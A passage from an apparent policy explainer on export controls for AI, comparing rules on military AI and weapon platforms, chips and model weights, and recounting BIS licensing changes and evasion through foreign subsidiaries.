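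He looks for differences between military and civilian AI in a model's inputs, its capabilities, the systems that people build with it, and their deployment. Data and algorithms reveal very little, because both sectors use the same ones. He considers computing power the most promising input, though he concedes that a cluster used for climate modelling could also run simulations for military planning. Deployment offers some clues, because a military version may need special hardware, testing in combat conditions and compatibility with existing weapons. A "specially designed" entry can still work at deployment, because software that connects a general model to a drone's weapons has an obvious function even if the model doesn't.

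Hickey also proposes restricting particular weapon platforms, and he uses the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as a case study. The treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Because it defined the missiles by range, inspectors didn't have to find out what each one was for. But these missiles had no civilian customers to object, whereas a similar rule for general-purpose models would affect hospitals and software companies.

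### Why governments control chips, and where that fails

Chips are much easier to control than models because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Training the model in the example within three months would take about 65,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed. That many chips need buildings, power and cooling, and each chip can be in only one place at a time. The finished weights would take up 1.5 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which would fit on a drive the size of a bank card, and a thief could copy them while leaving the originals in place.

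Chip controls can also stop someone from building a dangerous model, whereas controls on weights can only keep an existing model from spreading. Chip controls limit how many copies of a model a company can run, which matters more now that companies use large numbers of agents. They also don't require anyone to predict what a future model will be good at.

The main drawback of chip controls is that chips are even more general than models. A limit on chips affects a weather service and a weapons laboratory equally, so licensing officers have to tell the two apart by asking about the user. This is why there are exemptions for recommender systems and consumer chips, though each exemption makes the rule harder to enforce as well as fairer. Chip controls also do nothing about dangerous programs that need little computing power. The drug-discovery program that listed 40,000 toxins ran for less than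 six hours on one company's own server.

BIS said in 2025 that Chinese companies had also reportedly bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. In November 2026 it added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere, though it exempted companies with American parents. The A800, the foreign subsidiaries and the rented data centres were each a response to the rule then in force. BIS took a year or more to respond to some of them, and the chips that buyers received in the meantime still work.

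Better algorithms also weaken chip controls over time, and the controls give the target country a reason to design its own chips. China's draft restricts the export of designs for processors made with 14-nanometre or more advanced technology, which suggests its government thinks Chinese chip designs are now worth protecting.

Even a precise entry determines only whether an exporter needs a licence, and governments change their policies on when to grant one. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to export certain chips to China with case-by-case review. Ten months later, BIS tightened the rules on renting similar chips to Chinese companies.
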